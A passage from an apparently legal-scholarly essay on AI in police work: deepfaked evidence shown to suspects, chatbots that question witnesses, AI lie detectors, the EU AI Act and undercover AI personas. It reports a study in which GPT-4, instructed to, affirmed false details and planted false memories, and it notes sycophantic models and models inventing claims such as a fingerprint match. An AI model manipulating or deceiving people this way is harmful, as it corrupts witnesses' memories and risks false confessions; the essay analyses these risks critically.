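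Police already use AI images for other purposes. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* reports that detectives in Goodyear, Arizona, released a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a shooting suspect based on witness statements. The officer who made the images had tried ChatGPT on his old sketches. Police described the pictures as investigative tools, not grounds for an arrest.

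A police department in Maine posted a photograph of seized drugs that AI software had altered. When residents noticed the garbled packaging, the department insisted in a second post that "this is NOT an AI-generated photo" and suggested the packaging was foreign, as Futurism reported. It later deleted both posts. The officers who defended the picture seem to have believed it was genuine, so police could also show a suspect false evidence by mistake.

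### Whether a suspect could spot the fake

Tan and colleagues built an image collection, SLED-1400, to test whether people can recognise fake evidence. It contains 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as spoiled food, broken electronics, damaged cars and receipts. Six image generators each made a counterpart to every photograph, for a total of 1,200 fakes. The researchers showed 136 adults without special training 20 images each, half of them real, and asked whether each image was real or synthetic. They also asked four AI models the same question about every image.

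The participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, excluding the 5 percent of answers where they said they were unsure. They did much worse on output from the best generators.

| Images | Judged correctly by people | Judged correctly by AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.2% | 100% |
| Fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Fakes from Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
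| Fakes from GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Fakes from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Fakes from Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

Tan and colleagues describe the human results on the two strongest generators as indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates what people could do, because participants called 48.5 percent of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes fake, but only 35.8 percent of the real photographs. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, which is weak evidence. If a suspect assumes that one police exhibit in ten is forged (an invented figure), a feeling that a particular exhibit looks fake should raise his estimate that it is forged only from 10 to about 13 percent.

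Spending longer on an image did not help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0 percent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 percent, probably because people took longer over images they found hard to judge. Participants also did not improve during the session. Their confidence was a better guide to accuracy, since those who were completely certain were right 82 percent of the time.

Participants called 51.3 percent of the genuine receipts fake, the highest rate of that error in any category, but they also correctly identified 70.9 percent of the forged ones. If this carries over to other paperwork, a suspect who has reason to expect forgeries might doubt a laboratory report more readily than a photograph, though most suspects have no warning that evidence may be forged.

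Some features of the experiment made detection easier than it would be in an interview room. The researchers told participants that some images might be AI-generated, and nobody was accusing them of a crime. The researchers also used whatever image each generator produced, while a detective could make fifty and pick the best. Other features made detection harder, because participants could not zoom in and the images showed objects rather than people. A suspect who watches a deepfake of a close friend knows how that friend talks, but nobody appears to have measured how much this helps under interrogation.

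Earlier studies of faces and voices give mixed results. Healy cites an experiment in which people recognised one deepfake video 77.6 percent of the time and another only 46.7 percent, and generally tended to assume that videos were real. Researchers at University College London found that people detected faked speech 73 percent of the time, and that training did not improve this. Both studies predate current generators. More recent work is consistent with SLED-1400, including a 2025 study by Högemann and co-authors, cited by Tan and colleagues, in which people's accuracy fell substantially on images from more advanced models.

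Unlike the participants, an innocent suspect knows what he did. If a video shows him in a shop he has never entered, he can reject it without examining the footage. But he must then believe that the police forged it, and many people think police are not allowed to lie about evidence, let alone fabricate it. If he rules out forgery, the remaining explanations are a lookalike, a mistake or a gap in his memory. The students in Nash and Wade's experiment were much more likely to choose the last of these after seeing a doctored video. Even recognising the fake may not protect him, since a 2024 review by Newman and Schwarz, quoted by Logan, found that a manipulated photograph can affect memory even when people at first recognise it as manipulated.

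A recent Arizona case suggests that a video can still influence people who know it is artificial. After a jury convicted a man of shooting Christopher Pelkey dead at a traffic light, Pelkey's family showed the sentencing judge an AI-generated video of him, apparently a first in American courts, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The video combined real recordings with words that Pelkey's sister had imagined for him, including forgiveness for his killer. Everyone knew it was synthetic, but the judge called it genuine, treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart, and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years.

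*AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* on 30 September 2026. The judges held that the synthetic part was too unreliable because it presented the sister's words as if they came directly from the victim, and that telling the trial judge it was artificial did not fix this. The case has only limited relevance to interrogations, since a judge speaking kindly to a grieving family is in a very different position from a suspect. Its reasoning is still useful to the partner's lawyer, because the robbery video also shows a real person saying invented words, and nobody told the partner it was artificial. The prosecutor would reply that *Horcasitas* concerned fairness at sentencing, while *Connelly* keeps reliability out of the voluntariness test.

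### Proposals to ban deepfakes

Logan would ban police deepfakes outright. He sympathises with a ban on all police deceit in interrogations but thinks deepfakes deserve separate treatment, mainly because they are so realistic and suspects cannot detect them. He adds that a per se rule would help both police, who do not know in advance how far they may go under the voluntariness test, and judges, who struggle to apply it. He also expects jurors and witnesses to become sceptical of real recordings if courts approve police deepfakes. Guilty defendants could then benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to call genuine evidence fake once convincing fakes are common.

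The concern that deepfakes could lead jurors to distrust genuine evidence is the strongest reason for singling them out, because it applies much less to spoken lies. An officer's lie about fingerprints gives jurors little reason to distrust a security video. Logan's argument about pressure on the suspect is less well supported. He calls it "safe to presume" that deepfakes affect people at least as much as older forgeries, but no published experiment appears to have used a modern deepfake to obtain a confession. Healy concedes that the psychological studies he relies on do not concern deepfakes specifically.

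Healy wants courts to treat a confession as involuntary per se if police obtained it with a deepfake or another AI fabrication. He compares a spoken lie about what an accomplice said to hearsay, which he considers the weakest form of evidence, and says a recording of the accomplice would easily outweigh it. He also points to Marty Tankleff, who started to doubt his own memory after a detective lied to him about his father. Healy reasons that a video of Tankleff's father accusing him would have had a stronger effect. That is plausible, but the example also counts against Healy's rule, which would still allow the spoken lie that made Tankleff confess.

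Treating a confession as involuntary may limit its use more than a simple ban on the practice would. American prosecutors can use a statement taken without Miranda warnings to contradict a defendant who testifies differently at trial, but they cannot use an involuntary one even for that. Other legal scholars have since proposed Healy's rule, partly because judges could apply it easily. A court adopting it would have to depart from the totality of the circumstances test, as New Jersey's judges did in *Patton*, and would stop asking whether the deepfake caused the confession.

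A legislature can exclude a confession without deciding whether it was involuntary. Brickey therefore wants state legislatures to prohibit AI-made false evidence before police begin to use it, arguing that the Supreme Court has left much of interrogation to the states, whose rules are uneven. Acting early would also be easier politically, because no department would have to give up a method it relies on. But each state can protect only the people in its own system. A state law would not ordinarily bind federal agents, and a federal court would not have to exclude a confession they obtained.

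In the conclusion, Brickey goes further than the main proposal and calls for rules that keep AI out of police interrogations until more can be done about bias and false confessions. Taken literally, this would also stop a department from using AI to transcribe an interview, even though an accurate transcript can protect the suspect.

### Slobogin's objection and the case for a wider ban

Slobogin thinks none of this would be justified on grounds of coercion. He argues that police also put a suspect under pressure when they confront him with a real fingerprint match, and nobody calls that unconstitutional. If it were, even the PEACE method would be unlawful, and courts would have to throw out every confession prompted by an honest eyewitness who later turned out to be wrong. He thinks a fabricated exhibit puts no more pressure on a suspect than a real one, and perhaps less, because suspects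 "can often smell out the ruse". He would accept a ban on fabricated exhibits if they might confuse a jury, but to protect fair trials rather than to prevent coercion.

SLED-1400 weakens Slobogin's 2017 claim that suspects often detect fakes, but his main argument does not depend on that claim, because a suspect who is completely deceived feels no more pressure than real evidence would cause.

The comparison leaves out who gets shown the evidence. Real footage of a robbery mostly incriminates people who were there, so innocent suspects rarely face it. Police can make a deepfake of anyone they suspect, and they are most tempted to do so in weak cases, where the suspect is most likely to be innocent. Even if real and fake footage put the same pressure on a suspect, fakes would put more innocent people under it. Elsewhere, Slobogin partly addresses this by proposing to allow deception only against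 people whom police have probable cause to suspect. That would protect people suspected only on a hunch, but probable cause is a much lower standard than the proof needed to convict.

A suspect who recognizes that the evidence is fake may not feel reassured. He now knows that the officers are willing to forge evidence against him, and he may reasonably fear that they will do the same in court. How often suspects would react this way is unknown, but the possibility makes their ability to spot fakes a poor safeguard.

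Some scholars would instead ban all lies about evidence, and Slobogin lists several who wrote between 1996 and 2006. Miriam Gohara relied on evidence that deception can cause false confessions, and Margaret Paris argued that police lying damages public trust and cannot be kept within reasonable limits. Deborah Young thought lying might even reduce the amount of valid evidence police obtain. Nash and Wade's results help the case for a full ban. Nearly every student confessed after merely hearing about a video, so a ban on showing deepfakes might not change the number of confessions. It would mainly reduce the number of people who come to believe in their own guilt.

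A narrow ban may also make other lies look more acceptable. If a legislature bans only deepfakes, prosecutors can argue that it knew about other police deception and chose to allow it. The main argument against a general ban on police deception is that nobody knows how many true confessions police would lose, whereas a ban on deepfakes would not lose them any confessions they now obtain, unless they already use deepfakes in secret.

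### Where a ban would draw the line

A ban could cover only what AI makes, or anything that police fabricate. The table applies both versions to five tactics.

| What the suspect sees or hears | Ban on AI fabrications | Ban on any fabricated object |
|---|---|---|
| A Photoshopped still of him at the scene | Depends on which editing tool police used | Covered |
| An actor posing as a witness on tape | Not covered | Covered |
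| A real photograph sharpened by AI | Covered if the officer knows the detail is invented | Covered if the officer knows the detail is invented |
| Genuine footage from a different day | Not covered | Not covered unless police mislabel it |
| A spoken claim that a video exists | Not covered | Not covered |

Photoshop now includes generative AI alongside its older manual tools, so under an AI-only rule two pictures that look identical to the suspect could have different legal consequences, and the lawyers would have to argue about which command the officer used. Tapes raise a similar problem, because police can make them with an actor instead of AI, as they did in *Patton*.

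AI lets police imitate a person the suspect knows, which an actor seldom can. An actor can play an unnamed informant but would have trouble playing the partner's friend. This is a good reason for a statute to mention AI and to punish its use more severely, but it does not justify leaving actors out.

Sharpened photographs are harder to deal with because the officer may believe they are accurate. AI tools can "create[] false image detail", according to Criminal Legal News, which gives the example of software turning a smear on a number plate into "ABC-123". If police then show the picture to the owner of that car, they mislead him without lying. Courts have begun to face this problem with trial exhibits. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), which Criminal Legal News calls the first major ruling on AI-enhanced video, a Washington trial judge refused to admit a blurry phone recording that the defence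 in a triple-homicide case had enhanced with AI software.

A ban on deception should probably exclude honest mistakes, so that officers don't face the same sanction for a software error as for a forgery. A separate duty would fit these mistakes better, and could require officers to show the suspect the original beside the sharpened version and tell him that software had added detail. A similar rule could apply to Goodyear's composites. An officer would be lying if he called one a photograph, but not if he said that software made it from a witness's description.

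Police can use physical props to support a lie about a video without fabricating footage. Logan cites *State v. Grey* (1995), in which Montana police put a real camera in the shop where a crime had taken place to suggest that it had recorded the crime. The court found the confession coerced, partly for that reason.

### Two model clauses

A clause limited to AI might read:

> An officer may not show or play to a suspect any image, recording or document that the officer knows was generated or altered by AI to depict something that did not happen. A court may not admit a statement the suspect makes afterwards.

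This would stop the video in Logan's robbery, but not a detective who used ordinary editing software to change the time stamp on genuine shop footage so that the suspect seemed to be there during the robbery. Virginia's statute on questioning children avoids this gap for documents by covering forgeries made "by any means", with AI as one example.

A clause that covers any fabricated object might read:

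> An officer may not present a suspect with any document, image, recording or other object as evidence if the officer knows that someone made, altered, staged or labelled it to convey false information about the case. A court may not admit a statement the suspect makes afterwards.

The edited time stamp, the actor's tape, the Montana camera and the deepfake would all fall under it. But suppose the shop's camera filmed the suspect buying cigarettes a week before the robbery, and a detective plays him that clip and says, "That's you on Friday night." Nobody has made, altered, staged or labelled anything. The suspect sees his own face in the right shop, and examining the footage wouldn't help him, because it has no flaw to find.

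A legislature could add the words "or presents as something it is not" to the clause. The clause would then cover spoken lies about an object an officer shows, but an officer could still falsely claim to have a video without showing one. To cover that claim, a legislature would have to prohibit all false statements about evidence, as Illinois does for minors.

Both clauses also need a limit on how long the exclusion lasts. As written, they would exclude a confession that a suspect made months later with his lawyer present, long after he learned that the exhibit was fake. A legislature could let courts admit a later statement if prosecutors prove that the suspect had learned of the deception and been able to consult a lawyer before he spoke. A delay of a few hours alone should not be enough, because the suspect may still believe the video at the next interview.

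## AI systems that question witnesses and suspects

AI can take over some or all of an officer's decisions about what to ask. A program might suggest questions that the officer can ignore, take a first account from a witness with no officer present, or, most ambitiously, question a suspect by itself. Researchers have tested the more limited uses, mostly on volunteers who watched a short film, and know much less about the others.

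### What police already use

PoliceAI, a national centre that grew out of the work of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), opened in June 2026 to test AI tools and supply them to all 43 forces in England and Wales. It has about 50 staff and £75 million in government funding over three years. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* promises "faster, higher-quality investigations". Police can easily count the hours a tool saves, but they may not notice that it has distorted a witness's memory until the trial, if at all.

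Many of the tools now in use support interviews, for instance by transcribing or summarising them. Researchers have mapped dozens of British police AI tools, 40 percent of which use generative AI for at least one task, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some of these uses, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

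In a 2026 article, Milne and May, two forensic psychologists who study police interviewing, set out the case for wider use of AI. They suggest that chatbots could hold first interviews with many witnesses at once, freeing officers for other work, that software could prompt interviewers to ask open questions, and that avatars could play witnesses in training. They also think police are adopting AI without acceptable scientific standards, and that all of these uses need more research.

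| Use | What the software decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training avatar | The answers of a pretend witness | Built and tested with trainees |
| Live prompts to an officer | A suggested next question | Experiments with children and simulated children |
| First account from a witness | Which questions to ask, within a set series | Experiments with mock witnesses; some chatbots take crime reports from the public |
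| Lie detection | A score that may steer later questions | Spanish police used and dropped one tool; the EU funded a border pilot |
| Full interview of a suspect | Every question | Proposals, and a related study of security screening |

### How a question plants a memory

Each time witnesses recall an event, they rebuild it from partial traces and fill the gaps with whatever else they know, including things they have heard since. When false information distorts a later account, psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

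A question can convey false information by taking it for granted. Suppose that robbers arrived on foot, and an interviewer asks whether there was a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". To answer, the witness pictures the front of the store with a car outside. He is thinking about the camera, so he may not object to the car. If someone later asks how the robbers arrived, the car comes to mind easily, and he may take that as a sign that he saw it. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash and asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 32 percent of these students remembered broken glass, which the film did not show, compared with 14 percent of those who had been asked the question with "hit" instead.

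*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when software asks such questions. In the study, 200 adults watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without being questioned first. Three other groups of 50 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details such as the car. One group filled in an online survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4 and commented on their answers.

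The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false details. When one participant accepted the false detail about a car, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot in effect used a false evidence ploy on a witness. It replied that the answer did not match the records and that few people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

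| How participants met the false details | Planted details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five planted details, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. On average, participants who talked to GPT-4 accepted 1.8 of the five details, compared with 0.5 in the control group. The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, so a chat window seems to matter little by itself. The comments increased false memories and left people about twice as confident in them as the control group. These people were still more confident than the control group a week later.

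False memories in the control group nearly doubled during the week, although nobody had asked those participants the misleading questions. The first memory test included questions about the same false details, so it may have planted some of these memories. If so, even a neutral second interview carries some risk of doing the same.

Chan and colleagues measured the harm a chatbot can do when its instructions are bad. They did not include a human interviewer, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 did more damage than a careless officer would have done by asking the same questions and praising the answers. In a later experiment, described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who discussed an article with a misleading chatbot remembered more false information than any other group, and less of the true information.

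No police force would give a chatbot such instructions on purpose, but ordinary models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). Approving of someone's conduct is different from confirming their memory, but Milne and May report from their ongoing research, without giving figures, that AI which validates and elaborates on a person's account makes later recall significantly less accurate.

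### Prompting an officer

Police interviewing had serious faults long before AI. John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 interviews in England and Wales found that officers routinely sought to confirm what they already assumed. A national evaluation by Milne and Clarke in 2001 still found significant deficits. Milne and May say that later researchers have blamed time pressure and police culture as well as poor training. A program that suggests an open question at the right moment might help a rushed officer, who could still reject the suggestion.

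Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this arrangement in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*. They showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child together, then interviewed them online. For 40 of the children, an assistant typed each answer into ChatGPT and read its next question aloud. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38, using nearly the same written guidelines as ChatGPT.

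ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23. Both obtained a similar number of different correct details, but children gave about two false details in ChatGPT's interviews and about three in the students'. The main reason is that ChatGPT asked fewer questions, since the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. Neither ChatGPT nor the students followed the guidelines well. The instructions were to ask open questions, but 63 percent of ChatGPT's were closed.

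Professionals are a harder standard for AI to match than students. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professionals in two tasks. In the written task, GPT-4 and psychologists each produced follow-up questions to interview excerpts. Open invitations to say more made up 68 percent of GPT-4's questions and 5 percent of the psychologists'. GPT-4 did worse than professionals in the live task, where each interviewer had up to ten minutes with a simulated child. It averaged 8.7 questions that guidelines recommend and 17.7 that they discourage, while professionals averaged 18.8 recommended and 6.8 discouraged questions.

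These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. The difference between the tasks still matters, because a supplier could show police an impressive list of single questions from a tool that performs badly over a whole conversation. Writing good practice into a prompt also does not guarantee that the software will follow it. The researchers found that long instructions that included interviewing guidelines made GPT-4's questions too complicated, so they replaced the instructions with a few short rules.

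An officer might also stop checking the suggestions. Milne and May warn of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's output over one's own judgement, and say that experts rely on AI more when its output looks confident and well presented.

### First accounts from witnesses

Witnesses forget details while they wait for an interview, which is the best argument for having software question them early. The College of Policing in England and Wales advises officers to ask a few brief questions at or near the scene, but there may not be enough officers to do this after a large incident. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that asks questions based on this advice and stores the typed answers.

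The researchers divided 90 adults into three groups of 30 after a mock event. Ten minutes later, one group gave a first account to a person and another gave it to ChatCharlie, while the control group gave none. A week later, everyone had a full interview in person.

| First account | Correct details a week later | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
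| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

The chatbot and the person did not differ significantly on either measure, and both did better than no early account. The results for invented details are less clear because the paper's text and table contradict each other on whether people who had given an early account invented fewer details than the control group.

ChatCharlie's success is consistent with the harm that Chan and colleagues found, because ChatCharlie collected what people remembered, whereas the GPT-4 chatbot supplied false details and praised people for accepting them. Dando and Adam did not expose their participants to false information, so their study cannot show how well an early account protects a witness who later hears some. One experiment with children suggests that it can. *False memories to fake news* (2026) quotes its finding that interviewing children with the NICHD protocol, a structured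 method built on open questions, protected them against taking misinformation into their accounts.

A structured interview may help even when a language model conducts it. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and asked them to write a witness statement with a GPT assistant. The study compared an ordinary assistant with one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. People using the guided assistant had a better sense of their own memory, in that those who felt sure of what they had seen tended to recall it correctly. With the ordinary assistant, people who felt sure tended to trust the software more, and participants judged the intruder more harshly. The sample was small, and no group wrote without AI, so the results don't rule out harm from the guided assistant.

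Some ordinary users in that study asked GPT for details they might have missed. Real witnesses can do the same at home before police reach them. In July 2026, *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reported that a British trial had stopped because the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. A quick first account in a controlled form would at least record what a witness remembered before consulting a chatbot.

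Most of this evidence comes from healthy adults who watched a crime on a screen. Milne and May call the effect of AI on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities an urgent unknown.

### Reading and pressing a suspect

Witnesses usually want to help, but suspects have reasons to say less, and police have reasons to press them. Little research covers software that questions suspects. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Pollina and Barretta in which applicants undergoing security screening disclosed more about their drug use, drinking and criminal history to computer-generated agents than they did through self-report. Dando and Adam note that people may disclose more to a chatbot because it seems anonymous and does not judge them. That helps a frightened witness, but it could lead a suspect without a lawyer to forget that he is talking to the police.

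Software could also help a human interrogator apply pressure. A program might analyse a suspect's facial expressions, tone of voice, posture and demographic characteristics, and suggest a tactic. For example, it might detect that his voice tightened when his daughter was mentioned and suggest returning to the subject. Good interrogators already watch for such signs, but a program could compare each suspect with those in thousands of recorded interviews and find the approach that most often preceded a confession.

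The program, like researchers who observe interrogations, could not tell true confessions from false ones. If its designers counted every confession as a success, it would just as readily learn tactics that make innocent people give in as tactics that persuade the guilty. It may also misread emotions. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what people feel.

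Lie detection has gone further in practice. Spain's national police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to search the wording of robbery reports for signs that they were false, and stopped using it in 2024. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a pilot in which an animated border guard questioned volunteer travellers through a webcam while software scored their faces for signs of lying.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how people respond when such software accuses someone. They asked 373 people to judge whether written statements, on subjects such as car accidents and operations, were true. A slider beside each statement showed a verdict from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The researchers invented these verdicts but presented them as an AI lie detector's, and made them correct 89 percent of the time for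 some participants and 54 percent for others.

When the AI called a statement a lie, participants rated it about 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI had. When the AI called a statement true, they rated it only about 5 points closer to the deceptive end. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further participants' ratings moved from its own. Participants who used the better detector also separated lies from truth less well than it did alone. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the 89 percent detector scored 0.90 alone, and people who used it scored 0.76.

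Participants may have half-trusted the software at every level of confidence. This fits the averages and is a simpler explanation than the one the paper's title suggests, which is that confidence itself puts people off. If each participant halved the AI's score and then added seven points out of trust in the writer, a typical accusation of −25 would become −5.5, a move of 19.5 points. A typical favourable verdict of +25 would become +19.5, a move of 5.5 points. The moves would also grow with the AI's confidence, because halving a large score changes it more.

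They were also judging strangers and had nothing at stake. An accused person knows whether he is lying, so he worries more about whether the police believe the machine. Peter Reilly and Phillip Garrett both confessed after a machine's supposed verdict.

Detectives may also trust a lie detector more than the volunteers did. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, people who had chosen to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown them without asking. A detective who switches on a lie detector has made that choice. Even an accurate detector would mislead him if most of the people he tested were honest. If 100 of 1,000 witnesses lied, a detector that is right 89 percent of the time would correctly flag 89 liars and wrongly flag 99 honest people.

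### Warnings, coercion and cross-examination

In the United States, police must give Miranda warnings before they interrogate a suspect in custody. In *Rhode Island v. Innis* (1980), the Supreme Court defined interrogation as direct questioning or its equivalent, meaning words or actions that police should know are "reasonably likely to elicit an incriminating response". Police had arrested Thomas Innis over a shotgun killing, and he had asked for a lawyer. In the car, two officers remarked to each other that disabled children from a nearby school might find the gun and hurt themselves. Innis interrupted and led them to it. The Court decided that the officers' conversation was not interrogation.

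A program that asks a suspect about the crime is questioning him directly, and the *Innis* test does not require the questioner to be human. The test depends on what police should know, so a department could not avoid it by arguing that nobody had foreseen the exact question. A custody kiosk that asks a suspect only for his name and address would probably fall under the exception for routine booking questions, but it would be interrogating him if it then asked where he had been that night.

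*Innis* also bears on software that profiles suspects. The justices noted that the officers had no reason to think Innis was especially sensitive to the safety of disabled children, but said such knowledge could matter. A program that identifies a suspect's weak point gives the police that knowledge. Its findings could also help a defence lawyer in Kansas, because *Garrett* makes such knowledge relevant to misconduct.

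Someone must therefore give the warnings, but the law does not seem to require a person to speak them. Police already use printed forms, so a screen could display the warnings. Deciding whether the suspect understood is harder. A program might accept a click on "I agree" from an intellectually disabled man such as Henry Reynolds without detecting a problem.

The software would also have to recognise a request for a lawyer. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that police may continue an interview unless a reasonable officer would understand the suspect to be asking for a lawyer, and that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too ambiguous. No one has decided how to apply that standard to a program. The simplest answer is to make the software stop whenever a suspect mentions a lawyer.

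An interrogation program might, without being instructed to, tell a mother that she will lose her children unless she talks, as police did in *Lynumn*. Prosecutors might cite *Connelly* and argue that no officer coerced her. Courts should still treat the threat as the police department's own, because otherwise police could avoid the voluntariness test by using software to question suspects.

Language models sometimes produce false statements without being told to, so an AI interviewer might falsely report a fingerprint match. No officer would know that the report was false, so most of the state laws that protect minors would not apply, though Connecticut's might, because it also covers careless errors. A legislature could close this gap by treating every statement by a police program as the department's own, regardless of what anyone knew.

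At trial, a defence lawyer can ask a detective why he chose a question and whether he had already decided that the suspect was guilty. A program cannot take an oath, and if asked why it chose a question, it would generate a plausible explanation that may not match how it produced the question. The constitutional right to confront witnesses would give a defendant limited help, because it concerns people's testimony, and the prosecution would mainly be offering the defendant's own words.

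Testing the program could partly replace cross-examination. A defence expert could give it the same answers a hundred times and count how often it asked a leading question, or change one answer and see whether it became more accusatory. The expert would need the same model, instructions and settings used in the interview. Sun and colleagues questioned children through the public ChatGPT website, whose settings OpenAI had not published in detail, so nobody could recreate those interviews exactly. If the supplier keeps all three, the defence could learn more about the program than it usually learns about a detective.

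### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates these tools more directly than any American law. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include law enforcement systems used "as polygraphs or similar tools" and those that evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. The first category would cover a program that scores a suspect's voice for signs of lying, and the second would cover one that rates a witness's credibility. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible.

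No entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers questioning itself. A chatbot that asks witnesses set questions and stores the answers does not assess anyone, so its supplier could argue that it is not high-risk. If the script is completely fixed, the chatbot may not even count as AI under the Act. The supplier's argument would be weaker if the software chose follow-up questions by judging which answers were unreliable.

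Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police may therefore still use such a system on a suspect, although Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk. An interview room is also the officer's workplace, so software that analysed both people could be lawful to use on the suspect but unlawful to use on the officer.

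Another ban, which might reach further, prohibits AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A program that tricked an innocent person into confessing would seem to fall under it, but courts have not yet ruled on how the ban applies to police questioning.

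Article 50 requires suppliers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. It exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, with appropriate safeguards, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Suppliers must therefore make sure that a victim reporting a burglary to a police chatbot knows it is a chatbot, but a suspect might not be told. Police also have an exemption from the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

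The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, police in the EU could use a polygraph-like program without meeting those duties. Data protection law and national rules on evidence still apply, including Germany's ban on deceiving suspects. The Act does not cover the United Kingdom, where PoliceAI operates.

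### Conditions for an acceptable system

The evidence supports a cautious trial of software that takes first accounts from adult witnesses who would otherwise have to wait, but it does not yet support letting software question suspects alone. Police should meet four conditions for either use.

Interviewing experts should write a fixed set of questions for the software to choose from. The software should begin with an open invitation, then follow up only on details the witness has mentioned, using the witness's own words. It should acknowledge each answer in the same neutral way, since comments on answers did the most harm in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. Before buying such a system, police should test it on simulated witnesses and count how often it mentions a fact the witness did not supply. Fixed questions work badly when a witness says something unexpected, so an officer would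 have to follow up in those cases.

Keeping the case file out of the software and forbidding it to make any claim about the evidence would be safer than requiring it to tell the truth. A truthfulness rule would be hard to enforce, because a model can be wrong without anyone noticing. Under these restrictions, the software could not invent a fingerprint match that sounds like inside knowledge, or leak real details that later make a false confession look informed. If a suspect needs to answer real evidence, an officer should present it.

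The software should also say that it is a machine, even where Article 50 allows it not to. The reason is honesty more than protection. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a study by Cheng and colleagues found that knowing a reply came from AI did not protect people from its influence.

**Complete logs.** Police should record the whole session on video and keep every question, answer, score and instruction, along with the exact version of the model. If the software prompts an officer, the log should include the suggestions the officer rejected, since they may show where the prompts were leading. The supplier should have to keep a working copy of that version for as long as the conviction can be challenged, and the defence should have access to it.

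**Human takeover.** Police should decide in advance which events stop the software, because telling an officer to supervise is not enough. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who could overrule a lie-detection program reduced its accuracy from 69 percent to the level of guessing. The events should include any mention of a lawyer, a wish to stop, signs of confusion or distress, and the start of a confession. Interviews should also have a time limit, because software can keep questioning someone indefinitely. A trained officer should watch each interview live and be close enough to walk in, because a suspect in distress may try to harm himself, as Thomas Perez did. If no officer is available, the interview should wait.

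## AI personas in undercover investigations

Someone who chats online with an undercover AI persona doesn't know that he is dealing with the police, so American law gives him much less protection than a suspect who answers an AI interviewer. Police have posed as other people on the internet for decades. Generative AI can now produce the photographs and perhaps the conversation, but officers seem to have used it only for the photographs in the arrests reported so far.

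### How a persona works

An officer or a supplier first writes a character. Massive Blue, a New York company that sells personas to police, has pitched one called Jason, a shy, bilingual teenager whose parents came from Ecuador and who likes anime, gaming and hiking, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here*. An image generator then makes photographs of the character. Some officers instead use age-regression software to make their own faces look younger.

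Once the character has an account on an app or website, a language model can write its messages. For each reply, the software gives the model the character's description, the police instructions and the conversation so far. The instructions might require "Jason" to state his age early and forbid him from suggesting a crime. The software logs the exchange. Officers search the log for messages worth investigating and must then work out who sent them.

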